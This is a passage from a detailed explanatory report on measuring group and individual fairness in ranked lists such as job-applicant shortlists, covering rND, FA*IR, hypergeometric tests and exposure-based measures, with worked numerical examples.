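But these statistics still do not address one obstacle, the unequal value of positions. They give a move from twentieth place to nineteenth the same weight as a move from second to first. The protected group's absence from the last six places therefore exactly offsets its absence from the first six. An employer who reads only the first five names will see no protected applicants, yet the Mann–Whitney test gives the most equal result possible. The test is useful for checking whether one group tends to rank above the other across the whole list, but that may not be what matters to the applicants.

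### How each measure transfers

The table shows whether each measure works when an analyst has only a ranked list and each person's group. "Choice of k" means the measure works once someone has set the cut-off.

| Measure | Result on a ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, statistical parity | choice of k | nobody counts as selected without a cut-off |
| Impact ratio, elift, odds ratio, normalised difference | choice of k | they compare selection rates |
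| Mean difference | choice of k | it compares selection rates, though a version for average positions works unchanged |
| Standard deviations, as in *Castaneda* | choice of k | the formula also needs a correction if k is a large part of the pool |
| z-test, chi-square test | choice of k | short prefixes require an exact calculation instead |
| Mann–Whitney test, AUC | works unchanged | they use only the order |
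| Normalised mutual information | fails on the whole list, works with a choice of k | every order gives the same value |
| Regression | further data | it needs qualifications, and can then predict positions instead of decisions |
| Unexplained difference, propensity strata, belift | further data and choice of k | they need qualifications |
| Causal measures | further data and choice of k | they need qualifications and a diagram of causes |
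| Situation testing | further data and choice of k | it needs qualifications and a definition of similarity |
| Consistency | further data and choice of k | it needs the same data, and any cut-off between similar people lowers the result |
| Balanced residuals | further data | they need true outcomes to compare with the predicted ones |
| Equal opportunity, equalised odds | further data and choice of k | they need true outcomes even for people who were not selected |
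| Predictive parity | further data and choice of k | it needs true outcomes for the people selected |
| Balance conditions | further data | they need scores and true outcomes |
| Calibration within groups | fails | a position is not a probability |

Calibration does not carry over to rankings, but for a different reason from most of the other measures. Halving every score leaves a ranking unchanged but makes calibrated scores badly wrong, so one cannot tell from the order whether the scores were calibrated. *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk in which Maria Maistro of the University of Copenhagen made a similar point, and describes calibration and the two balance conditions as not directly applicable to rankings.

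A calibrated score also does not guarantee a balanced list. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* describes two equally sized groups with base rates of two thirds and one third, and a model that predicts everyone's risk perfectly. Selecting the people with the highest scores over-represents a group at some thresholds and under-represents it at others, relative to its share of the people who have the predicted property.

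### Was the claim too strong?

*A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) goes further, stating that although the literature contains many fairness measures, "none are directly applicable to rankings". It cites Žliobaitė's survey for these measures. The paper presents software that summarises how a ranking was made and whether it is fair.

A table in the preprint of that survey contradicts this. Žliobaitė marks three absolute measures as directly applicable to ordered outcomes: AUC, mutual information and balanced residuals. Her example of an ordered outcome, however, is a bank that sorts customers into gold, silver and bronze, with many people in each category. In a ranking, each position holds one person, so knowing the position always reveals the group. For eight protected and twelve comparison applicants, the normalised mutual information is 0.47 in every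 order. An analyst can combine positions into bands, but the result depends on the bands chosen. Two bands of ten give 0 for the twenty-applicant list, while bands that follow its three blocks give 0.79.

Balanced residuals require true outcomes, so AUC and the closely related Mann–Whitney test are the only measures in the survey that apply directly to a ranking. Yang and colleagues slightly overstated their case. Their own software also uses a test of proportions from the same survey, treating the first k items as a set. Most of the older measures can be adapted to a ranking in the same way, if someone can justify the value of k.

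### When a ranking is a yes/no decision

Sometimes the decision itself determines k, so the choice needs no justification. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues describe a conference with limited places, where the organisers rank the applicants and admit the first k. Everyone admitted attends the same event, so nobody gains by being ranked first instead of last among them. Zehlike and colleagues call this set selection, a special case of ranking that ignores the order within the top k. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* treats the allocation of scarce medical resources in the same way, since a patient's position no longer matters after selection.

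In these cases the old measures apply in full, because the cut-off is known and places above it have equal value. An exact test accounts for the fixed number of places. Small numbers, missing outcomes and an incomplete pool can still cause problems, but they would cause the same problems if a committee had chosen the people without ranking them. If the employer hires exactly eight of the twenty applicants for identical jobs, an impact ratio of 0.5 correctly describes the outcome, whatever the ratio would have been at k = 10.

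This argument is especially strong in court. A rejected applicant usually complains about a decision already made, so the parties can find out how many people the employer selected and don't have to guess how other employers might have used the same list.

Researchers studying rankings also continue to use this approach. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) defines a set of k favourable positions, which turns the ranking into a yes/no outcome. Yashwant and colleagues write that definitions for classifiers "transfer imperfectly" to shortlists, but they apply the four-fifths rule to the applicants who remain in the top k.

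A result for one decision may not describe the software that produced the ranking. If the conference organisers have a waiting list and some people withdraw, the order just below the cut-off matters. If they hire a larger hall next year, the same ranking method may favour a different group. A vendor that sells to employers who interview three people and to others who interview thirty has no single cut-off, k, to test.

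## Checking the list at many cut-offs, 2016 to 2025

The first fix was to use many cut-offs instead of one. A measure of proportions works on any top portion of a ranking, so an analyst can apply it to the first ten people, the first twenty and so on, and combine the results. Yang and Stoyanovich added up the gaps in proportions in 2016. A year later, FA\*IR tested whether chance could explain them.

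### Adding up the gaps

The simplest of Yang and Stoyanovich's three measures is the normalised discounted difference, or rND:

rND = (1 ÷ Z) × sum over cut-offs i of ( |protected share of the first i − protected share of the pool| ÷ log₂ i )

The vertical bars mean the sign of the gap does not matter. Yang and Stoyanovich placed a cut-off every ten places. Z is the largest value the sum could reach for a pool of the same size and composition, so rND runs from 0, when the shares match at every cut-off, to 1.

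Dividing by the logarithm gives early cut-offs more weight. The idea comes from nDCG, a standard score for search engines that is higher when good results appear near the top. Since log₂ 10 is about 3.3 and log₂ 100 is about 6.6, a gap in the first ten places counts twice as much as an equal gap in the first hundred.

The discount lowers the weight of later cut-offs slowly. A list of 1,000 people has 100 cut-offs. The first carries 2.5% of the total weight, and those after the 100th place together carry 84%. The top of the list matters somewhat more than its share of the weight, because everyone in the first ten is also counted at every later cut-off.

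The second measure, rKL, replaces the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of proportions:

divergence = sum over groups of ( share of the prefix × log( share of the prefix ÷ share of the pool ) )

The divergence is 0 when every group has the same share of the prefix as of the pool. Unlike rND, it works without modification for several ethnic or age groups at once. It is also smooth at zero, where the absolute value in rND has a sharp corner. This matters for software meant to reduce unfairness in small steps, because the direction of each step usually depends on the slope of the measure.

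The third measure, rRD, uses the ratio of protected people to comparison people. At each cut-off, the analyst subtracts the ratio in the pool from the ratio in the prefix. If either group's count is zero, Yang and Stoyanovich set the ratio to 0.

That rule causes trouble when the protected group is the majority. In a pool of 800 protected people and 200 others, the ratio is 4:

| Protected people in the first ten | Ratio | Gap from the pool's ratio |
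|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | set to 0 | 4 |

Under rRD, one protected person too many can produce a gap three times as large as one too few. A top ten made up entirely of protected people scores as far from parity as one with none, and closer to parity than one with nine. Yang and Stoyanovich concluded that rRD is meaningful only if the protected group makes up at most half the pool and the ranking does not favour it.

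### Tests on artificial lists

To see how the measures behave, Yang and Stoyanovich wrote a program that produces rankings with a chosen degree of unfairness. It splits an existing ranking into two queues, one for each group, and keeps the order within each. It then fills each place in the new ranking by taking the first person in the protected queue with probability f, and otherwise the first person in the comparison queue. When one queue is empty, it fills the remaining places from the other.

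If f is 0, the whole comparison group comes first, and if f is 1, the whole protected group comes first. If f equals the protected group's share of the pool, neither group has an advantage.

They generated lists of 1,000 people with 200, 500 or 800 in the protected group. Both rND and rKL were lowest when f matched the group's share (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8) and rose as f moved away in either direction. Having too few people from the comparison group near the top raised rND, just as having too few from the protected group did.

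These results confirm that the formulas work as intended, but the test is easy. The program uses the same probability for every place until one group runs out, so any disadvantage starts at the top and continues down the list. It is very unlikely to produce a ranking like that of the twenty applicants, where the protected group is missing from the top and then fills eight places in a row.

### Defendants and bank customers

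Yang and Stoyanovich then ranked the nearly 7,000 defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data by risk score, by risk score for violent offences and by number of previous arrests. Black defendants made up 51% of the data and women 19%.

| Ranking | Protected group | rND | rKL | rRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | black | 0.44 | 0.17 | not applicable |
| Risk of violent reoffending | black | 0.44 | 0.18 | not applicable |
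| Previous arrests | black | 0.23 | 0.04 | not applicable |
| Risk of reoffending | women | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Risk of violent reoffending | women | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Previous arrests | women | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.16 |

Yang and Stoyanovich remarked that the ranking by arrests looks much more unfair under rND than under rKL, but the two measures disagree less than this suggests. For small gaps, rKL grows roughly with the square of the gap, so halving the gap halves rND but cuts rKL to about a quarter. The drops in the table, from 0.44 to 0.23 for rND and from 0.17 to 0.04 for rKL, are consistent with this. Values of the two measures are therefore not directly comparable, and an rKL of 0.04 does not mean that a ranking is nearly fair.

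Here a high position means a high predicted risk. Neither measure shows which group ranks higher, so a reader needs the underlying shares to find out. Those shares may be slightly off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* notes that researchers had mostly used ProPublica's files without checking them for the processing error described earlier.

The second dataset was the same data on 1,000 German bank customers that the Pisa team had searched for discriminatory rules. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked the customers by the size of their loan, by its duration and by a sum of several characteristics. The protected groups were women, people under 25 and people under 35. Across these rankings, rND ranged from 0.05 to 0.41 and rKL from 0.01 to 0.15. rRD ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 for people under 25, the only group small enough for that measure.

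The results for women are unreliable. Yang and Stoyanovich reported that 69% of the customers were women, but *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists 690 men and 310 women, so they seem to have swapped the two. The survey's count is also doubtful, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, reports severe coding errors in the widely used version. Single men and women who were not single share one code, so nobody can recover a customer's sex. The Pisa team's figures for "women who were not single" may therefore include single men.

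The lowest values should also be compared with chance. If 1,000 people were ranked at random, with 15% of them in the protected group, rND would average about 0.05. For such a list, a value of 0.05 is therefore no evidence of unfairness, while 0.41 is far higher than random ordering would produce.

### rND on the twenty applicants

The protected group makes up 8 of the 20 applicants, a share of 0.4. With a cut-off every ten places, there are two prefixes to check, the first ten applicants and all twenty. The first ten include four protected applicants, so the protected share is 0.4 in both prefixes. Both gaps from the overall share are therefore 0, and so is rND, which is its value for a perfectly fair ranking.

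With a cut-off every five places, the result is quite different:

| Cut-off | Protected applicants | Share | Gap | Gap ÷ log₂ of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.206. The largest possible sum, which occurs when all eight protected applicants come first, is 0.413. Dividing the first sum by the second gives an rND of about 0.50. With a cut-off every two places instead of every five, rND would be 0.57. With cut-offs every five places, rKL is 0.45.

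The analyst therefore no longer has to choose a single cut-off, but must choose how far apart to space the cut-offs. The spacing matters less in long lists, where a reversal within ten places has little effect on the total. Later researchers have changed the spacing to suit their data. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025), which studies search results, checks only at cut-offs of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 documents.

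The value of 0.50 also includes a contribution from the fifteenth place, where the protected group has more than its share. This surplus adds to the total, as a shortage would, instead of offsetting the shortage at the top.

It is also unclear whether 0.50 is high. Random orderings of these twenty applicants would have an average rND of 0.24 with five-place cut-offs, and about 8% would score at least 0.50. Perfect proportions at every cut-off are unusual in a list this short, so 0 is a poor benchmark.

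Later comparisons also found formal flaws in rND, but the related measure rKL is still used. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* applies rKL and a similar measure from LinkedIn to rankings based on several criteria whose importance is uncertain. A program simulates many rankings with random weights for the criteria and gives the fairer rankings more influence on the final order.

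### FA\*IR and the binomial test

FA\*IR, which Zehlike and colleagues published in 2017, checks whether any prefix holds fewer protected people than chance would plausibly produce, rather than adding up gaps. The user supplies a target share p and an acceptable rate of false alarms, usually 10%.

The test imagines that someone filled each place by tossing a biased coin that gives it to a protected person with probability p. This is Yang and Stoyanovich's generator with f equal to p. For a prefix of length k that contains x protected people, the chance of seeing so few is:

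P(x or fewer) = sum over j from 0 to x of C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. A prefix fails if the chance is at or below a threshold, and the whole ranking fails if any prefix does.

With p = 0.5, for example, the chance of no protected people in the first three places is 0.5³, or 0.125. In the first four it is 0.0625. At a threshold of 0.1, a list may therefore begin with three comparison people but not with four. Repeating the calculation for every prefix gives the minimum number of protected people for each length, so an auditor only has to count down the list. The table shows the place at which each minimum takes effect:

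| Target share p | At least one by place | At least two by place | At least three by place | At least four by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The minimum is always below the expected number. With p = 0.5, the first ten places should hold five protected people on average, but three are enough to pass.

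Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the table with three searches on the job platform XING, treating the less common sex in each search as the protected group. Among the first ten economists, the only woman was in first place. Among the first ten copywriters, the only woman was seventh. The first ten market research analysts included two men.

| Search | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
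| Economist | passes | fails | fails |
| Copywriter | passes | fails | fails |
| Market research analyst | passes | passes | fails |

With p = 0.4, the table requires at least one woman in the first five places and at least two in the first nine. The copywriter list fails at the fifth place and the economist list at the ninth. Both lists have one woman in the first ten, so checking only the first ten would not distinguish them. Checking every prefix shows that the copywriter list has no women in the first six places.

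The test detects only shortages of protected people, so a list with far too many of them passes. To detect both kinds of imbalance, an analyst has to run the test once for each group. The "nutritional label" software by Yang and colleagues does this, and displays the FA\*IR result next to the results of a test of proportions and a test that compares pairs.

FA\*IR can also reorder a ranking that fails. It takes the best remaining protected person whenever the table requires one, and otherwise the best remaining person from either group.

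### Correcting for many tests

A ranking has to pass at every prefix, so the risk of failing by chance grows with the length of the list. With p = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1 at each of twenty prefixes, about 18% of the lists that the coin tosses produce would fail, although all of them are fair by definition.

A stricter threshold for each prefix can correct this. If the tests were independent, 100 of them would each need a threshold of about 0.001 to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 10%. But the prefixes overlap, so a list with too few protected people in its first nine places will often have too few in its first ten. Many of the false alarms therefore coincide, and the threshold can be much higher than 0.001. For p = 0.5, Zehlike and colleagues calculated thresholds of 0.0207 for 100 places and 0.0096 for 1,000.

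To calculate the overall false-alarm rate, a program divides the list into blocks that end where the required minimum of protected people goes up. For p = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, the first four blocks contain 4, 3, 2 and 3 places. The program calculates the probability that a coin-toss list meets that minimum at the end of every block. It then repeats the calculation with other thresholds until the overall rate is 10%.

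This search at first failed for short lists with a low target, because the minimum numbers can only change by whole people, so the rate of false alarms jumps and may never equal 10%. For 40 places, the 2017 paper gives no threshold for any p below 0.5. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*, solved the problem by searching the possible tables of minimum numbers for the one with the rate closest to 10%.

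With p = 0.4, their method gives a threshold of about 0.05 for the twenty applicants. The list must then include one protected applicant by the sixth place, two by the tenth, three by the fourteenth and four by the seventeenth. The overall rate of false alarms is 9.8%. The actual list fails because it has no protected applicant in the first six places. It would have passed if the protected applicant in seventh place had been sixth.

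The correction makes it harder to detect a disadvantage among the first few names, which may be all that a recruiter reads, and this effect grows with the number of places tested. With p = 0.5 and no correction, a list must include a protected person by the fourth place. If an auditor tests 100 places, the corrected test requires one only by the sixth place, and if the auditor tests 1,000, only by the seventh. An auditor who knows that nobody looks beyond the first twenty names should therefore test only those.

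### Drawing from a finite pool

The coin tosses in FA\*IR treat each place as independent, as the formula from *Castaneda* does. hyperFA\*IR (2025), by Cartier van Dissel and colleagues, draws people without replacement instead, which amounts to comparing the ranking with random shuffles of the same people. The number of protected people in a prefix then follows the hypergeometric distribution.

For the first six of the twenty applicants, before any correction for multiple tests, the two models give:

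- binomial: 0.6⁶ = 0.047
- hypergeometric: 12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18 × 9/17 × 8/16 × 7/15 = 0.024

The same list looks about twice as unusual when the test takes account of the size of the pool.

The models differ even more at the bottom. The last six places contain no protected applicants, so only 6 of the first 14 people come from the comparison group. The chance of so few is 0.15 under the binomial model, which is unremarkable, but 0.024 under the hypergeometric model, the same as for the top six. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues prove that a two-sided hypergeometric test of the first k places always gives the same result as a two-sided test of the places below them. The binomial test lacks this property, so a ranking can pass it for the first k places even when one group fills all the places below them.

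The correction for multiple tests is too complicated for the block method when draws are made without replacement, so hyperFA\*IR uses simulation. It shuffles the pool many times, and for each shuffle it calculates how unlikely each prefix is and records the lowest probability. The corrected threshold is the value that 10% of these lowest probabilities fall at or below. A margin of error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.5 million shuffles.

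The same simulation can also score a particular ranking. The score is the share of shuffles with a prefix at least as unlikely as the ranking's least likely prefix. For twenty applicants, there are only 125,970 ways to arrange the two groups, few enough to count in full. In 6,847 of them, some prefix has a shortage of protected applicants at least as unlikely as the one in the first six places. The score is 5.4%, compared with 9.8% under the binomial model. Under both models, the list fails at the 10% level but would pass at the 5% level.

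Cartier van Dissel and colleagues applied their method to three cohorts at the elite university mentioned earlier, which had recently admitted more students from low-income families under a government scholarship scheme. They ranked the students by grades and tested the whole list at the 10% level.

| Cohort | Protected group | Share of the cohort | Position in the ranking | Hypergeometric score | Binomial result |
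|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | low socioeconomic status | 58% | under-represented except at the very top | 4.11%, unfair | unfair, with a higher score |
| Second | low socioeconomic status | 32% | close to proportional | above 70%, fair | above 70%, fair |
| Third | women | not stated | over-represented except at the very top | 1.68%, unfair | fair |

In the third cohort, all the women appear in roughly the first 70% of the list, so the remaining places contain only men. The hypergeometric test detects this pattern, which the binomial test misses.

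"Unfair" has a narrow meaning here because the test does not examine why the groups' grades differ. The researchers also seem to have chosen the direction of the test after seeing which way each list leaned, which can roughly double the rate of false alarms. Doubling the first cohort's score to allow for this gives about 8%, still below 10%.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues recommend the simpler binomial model when the pool is unknown or very large, for instance when an auditor tests the first ten results of a web search. They prefer the hypergeometric model when the prefix is a large part of the pool, when the protected group is small, or when low positions have consequences, as on a waiting list for housing.

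### Who chooses the target

In rND and the basic version of hyperFA\*IR, the target is the protected group's share of the pool. FA\*IR lets the user choose any target p. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) lists three common targets: equal shares for every group, each group's share of all items available for ranking, and each group's share of the relevant items. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* uses the third.

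The choice can decide the result. Suppose that ten of the twenty applicants would do the job well and two of these are protected. Or suppose, as in the earlier example, that a filter had removed twelve more protected applicants, so that the full pool was 20 protected people out of 32. FA\*IR would then give the following results for the same list:

| Basis for the target | p | Chance of no protected applicant in the first six | Result, corrected for twenty prefixes |
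|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable applicants | 0.2 | 0.26 | passes |
| Share of the list | 0.4 | 0.047 | fails |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.016 | fails |
| Share of all who applied | 0.625 | 0.003 | fails |

Zehlike and colleagues expect p to come from a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment. They mention a Spanish law under which women must make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts, and a goal of 12% for workers with disabilities in American federal agencies. They write that the minimum is unambiguous in a real application.

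That is true of a Spanish party's list of candidates, but much less so of ordinary hiring. Title VII does not set a target share for any group, and the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, so someone at the employer or the software company has to pick a number. *FairSearch* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2019) adds FA\*IR to a widely used open-source search engine and makes p a setting sent with each search request. In the paper's example, the list of XING economists passes at p = 0.3, but the software reorders it at p = 0.5.

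A vendor who wants a ranking to pass therefore has a reason to choose a low p. An outside auditor can guard against this by reporting the highest p at which the ranking still passes, or by using the share of the pool as p, which doesn't depend on anyone's preference once the pool is settled.

A target above the group's share of the pool raises a further problem, because the protected group runs out. If half of the places went to protected applicants, all eight would be gone after about sixteen places, leaving only comparison applicants at the bottom. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues avoid this by weighting the draws. Each protected person gets a weight of:

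ω = (target ÷ (1 − target)) × ((1 − share of the pool) ÷ share of the pool)

For a target of 0.5 and a share of 0.4, ω is 1.5. The eight protected applicants then count as 12 against the 12 others, so the first place is equally likely to go to either group. As the draws continue, the protected group's share of the filled places moves back towards its share of the pool. This is less strict than a fixed quota of one half throughout the list, and an employer bound by such a quota could not use it.

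The target also depends on a judgment about whether the grounds for the ranking were appropriate. Zehlike and colleagues say that an algorithm cannot make this judgment, and they expect users to know already that the grounds were inappropriate.

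## Measuring the attention each position receives, 2018 onward

Yang and Stoyanovich's measures and the FA\*IR test count how many members of a group appear above each cut-off. From 2018, researchers instead weighted each position by the attention it receives and added up the weights for each group. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, a 2021 overview, explains that a tiny difference in relevance can move someone to a position that far fewer people look at, and that counting people at set positions does not fully capture this.

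### Exposure

Exposure is the attention that a position is assumed to receive. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define a position's weight as the fraction of users who examine it. For their examples they took the weights from nDCG, the search-engine score behind the discount in rND:

weight of position k = 1 ÷ log₂(k + 1)

First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5, tenth place 0.29 and twentieth place 0.23. A group's exposure is the average weight of its members' positions:

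group exposure = sum of the weights of the positions that members hold ÷ number of members

For the twenty-applicant list, the weights add up as follows:

| Positions | Group | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | comparison | 3.305 |
| 7 to 14 | protected | 2.307 |
| 15 to 20 | comparison | 1.429 |

The protected group's exposure is 2.307 ÷ 8, or 0.288 per applicant. The comparison group's is 4.734 ÷ 12, or 0.394. The ratio is 0.73, so the average protected applicant gets 27% less attention than the average comparison applicant. The Mann–Whitney test showed no difference between the groups, but exposure gives the top six positions more than twice the value of the bottom six.

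A ratio of 0.73 is below four-fifths, but that threshold was written for selection rates. The ratio is also weak evidence of bias in a list this short, since a random order would produce one this low roughly 10% of the time. For more than two groups, *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the lowest average attention of any group by the highest.

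### Three conditions

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run the search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first, although their average relevance is only 0.03 higher. Singh and Joachims say that the women then get 30% less exposure, but their position weights give average exposures of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is 45% less.

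They propose three conditions, each requiring some quantity to be equal in both groups. The last column applies them to the twenty applicants, assuming as before that those in positions 1 to 4, 7 to 10, 15 and 16 would do the job well.

| Condition | Quantity that must be equal | Closest measure for yes/no decisions | Ratio on the twenty-applicant list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | exposure | statistical parity | 0.73 |
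| Exposure proportional to relevance | exposure ÷ average relevance | people selected per qualified person | 0.73 |
| Clicks proportional to relevance | expected clicks ÷ average relevance | equal opportunity | 0.61 |

Half of each group is suitable, so dividing by average relevance leaves the ratio at 0.73. For the last condition, Singh and Joachims assume that a user clicks on anyone they examine and find relevant. If relevance is yes or no, the condition compares the average exposure of each group's suitable members. The average is 0.31 for the protected group and 0.51 for the comparison group, whose best people hold the first four places.

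Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, describe exposure proportional to relevance as the ranking version of equal opportunity. The two are only loosely similar, because the exposure condition also counts attention that goes to a group's unsuitable members, so a ranking could satisfy it by promoting unsuitable people from the protected group. The condition on clicks would not count that attention.

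Singh and Joachims called the two relevance-based conditions "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact". Raj and Ekstrand renamed the corresponding ratios because these terms have other meanings in fairness research, as they do in employment law.

Like statistical parity, which ignores qualifications, equal exposure ignores relevance. This hardly matters in the job example, because equalising exposure lowers the ranking's usefulness to employers, measured by nDCG, by only 0.4%. But if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, requiring equal exposure would produce the same ranking, and about half the people near the top would be unsuitable.

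Making exposure proportional to relevance can be impossible. Suppose that two of the eight protected applicants and eight of the twelve others are suitable. The protected group's average relevance is then 0.375 times the comparison group's. Even if all eight protected applicants came last, their average exposure would be 0.57 times the comparison group's, because the logarithmic weights fall slowly. No ordering or mixture of orderings can therefore satisfy the condition.

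### Why a fixed list can fail

A single fixed list often cannot meet these conditions even when a mixture of lists can. In the six-person example, the weights add up to 3.30, so equal exposure requires 1.65 for each group. Whichever group holds first place gets at least 1.74, its total when its other two members come fifth and sixth. A platform can solve this by showing different orders to different employers. If half the employers see a man first, then the three women, then the other two men, and the other half see the same pattern with the sexes swapped, both groups receive the same exposure on average.

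Singh and Joachims find the best mixture in two steps. A program first calculates the probability of each person appearing in each position, choosing the probabilities that are most useful to employers while meeting the fairness condition. It then breaks these probabilities down into a set of ordinary rankings, each with its own probability, and the platform draws one for each search. Two rankings are enough to give equal exposure in the job example.

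Longer lists offer more ways to balance two groups' exposure without randomising, but a balanced list can still place most of one group low. If one protected applicant came first in the list of twenty and the other seven held positions 11 to 17, the exposure ratio would be 0.99. An employer who read only the first ten names would see one protected applicant and nine others. FA\*IR, with a target of 0.4 and its correction for twenty prefixes, would fail this list at the tenth place. The exposure ratio allows one applicant's high position to offset the low positions of the other seven, but a test of every prefix does not.

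For individuals, a fixed list almost always fails. Two equally good applicants cannot share a position, so one of them gets more attention.

### Equity of attention

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore measure fairness to individuals over a series of rankings. Each person's total attention should be proportional to their total relevance. They scale both quantities to add up to 1 in each ranking, then calculate:

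unfairness = sum over people of |total attention − total relevance|

Suppose five equally relevant people appear repeatedly in the same search, and users look only at the top result. Each person deserves 0.2 of the attention per search. If the order is fixed, the person in first place receives 0.8 more than they deserve each time and the others each receive 0.2 less, so unfairness grows by 1.6 per search. If the five take turns in first place, unfairness returns to zero after every fifth search.

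Biega and colleagues' program reorders each new ranking to reduce the unfairness accumulated so far, without letting the ranking's quality fall below a chosen level. They tested it on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. When they repeated one ranking 20,000 times, unfairness grew steadily under the original order. Reordering without a limit on quality kept unfairness from growing. Where only the top listing received attention, unfairness came close to zero each time all the listings had taken a turn at the top.

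Airbnb ratings suit this method because many of them are nearly equal, so swapping listings barely lowers the ranking's quality. In artificial data where relevance fell steeply and only the top result received attention, the program could not improve on the original order even when allowed to lose half of that quality.

### Expected exposure

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* that adding up attention over different searches lets a system compensate people in searches where they aren't relevant. A nurse who is owed attention gains little from appearing in a search for accountants. Diaz and colleagues instead consider repetitions of the same search, and require that people of equal relevance have equal expected exposure.

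Their target is the average exposure under an ideal system, which puts the relevant people first and shuffles people of equal relevance at random. With logarithmic weights and ten suitable applicants out of twenty, each suitable applicant should expect the average weight of the first ten places, 0.454. Each unsuitable one should expect 0.250. In the actual list, the first applicant gets 1, more than twice the target, while the sixteenth, who is equally suitable, gets 0.245. The measure adds up the squared gaps between actual and target exposure:

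expected exposure loss = sum over people of (expected exposure − target exposure)²

Diaz and colleagues split this loss into two parts, one for how unevenly the system spreads attention and one for how much attention goes to relevant people. More shuffling spreads attention more evenly but gives less of it to relevant people. The shuffling can range from none, which gives a fixed list, to a completely random order, which treats everyone equally but is useless to the reader.

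The *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a research competition that used this approach. Entrants had to return several rankings for each search, and the organisers compared the expected exposure of the documents' authors with the target.

An employer with one vacancy may run a search only once. Shuffling then gives equally good applicants the same chance of being near the top, but only one of them ends up there. The case for randomising is stronger on a job platform, where many employers run similar searches.

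### Attention-weighted rank fairness

Attention-weighted rank fairness applies to a single list and does not require relevance. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, devised it, and Raj and Ekstrand gave it its name:

attention-weighted rank fairness = distance between the groups' shares of attention and their target shares

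In the twenty-applicant list, the protected group receives 2.307 of the total weight of 7.040, or 32.8%. If the target is its 40% share of the pool, the gap is 7.2 percentage points. The measure also works with several groups at once and with uncertain membership, such as when an auditor can only infer from a first name that someone is probably a woman.

Sapiezynski and colleagues originally used it to test whether any plausible pattern of attention would make a list fair. They ran the test on 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a résumé search engine. With a strict threshold of one standard error, about 6% of the lists under-represented women and 3% under-represented men whatever the pattern. With a threshold of two standard errors, every list passed. When they assumed that recruiters view between 10% and 50% of a list on average, women were under-represented more often than men. The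 researchers present these results as a demonstration rather than an audit because they did not know how recruiters read the lists.

### How attention falls with rank

All these measures depend on the weights. Researchers can measure attention directly by tracking users' eyes. *Internet Advertising* (2012) describes a 2005 study by Thorsten Joachims and colleagues, in which people looked at and clicked on lower-ranked search results less. Clicks are cheaper to collect, but a result may get many clicks because it is good rather than because it is near the top. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) mentions swap experiments as a way to separate the effects of quality and position. If clicks change when two results trade places, the change must come from their positions.

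Sapiezynski and colleagues cite estimates that the first result on Google gets about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. The pattern largely persists when the results appear in reverse order, so position itself affects clicks. They argue that logarithmic weights fall far too slowly to match this behaviour. With those weights, the last eight results in a list of 100 would together receive more attention than the first.

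They prefer geometric weights, which assume that the reader has the same chance s of stopping after each name:

weight of position k = s × (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹

The choice makes a large difference to the twenty-applicant list:

| Assumed pattern of attention | First place's share of attention | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to all twenty | 5% | 1 |
| Geometric, 5% chance of stopping | 8% | 0.94 |
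| Geometric, 10% chance of stopping | 11% | 0.79 |
| Logarithmic | 14% | 0.73 |
| Geometric, 30% chance of stopping | 30% | 0.19 |
| Geometric, 50% chance of stopping | 50% | 0.02 |
| Equal attention to the first fourteen only | 7% | 2 |

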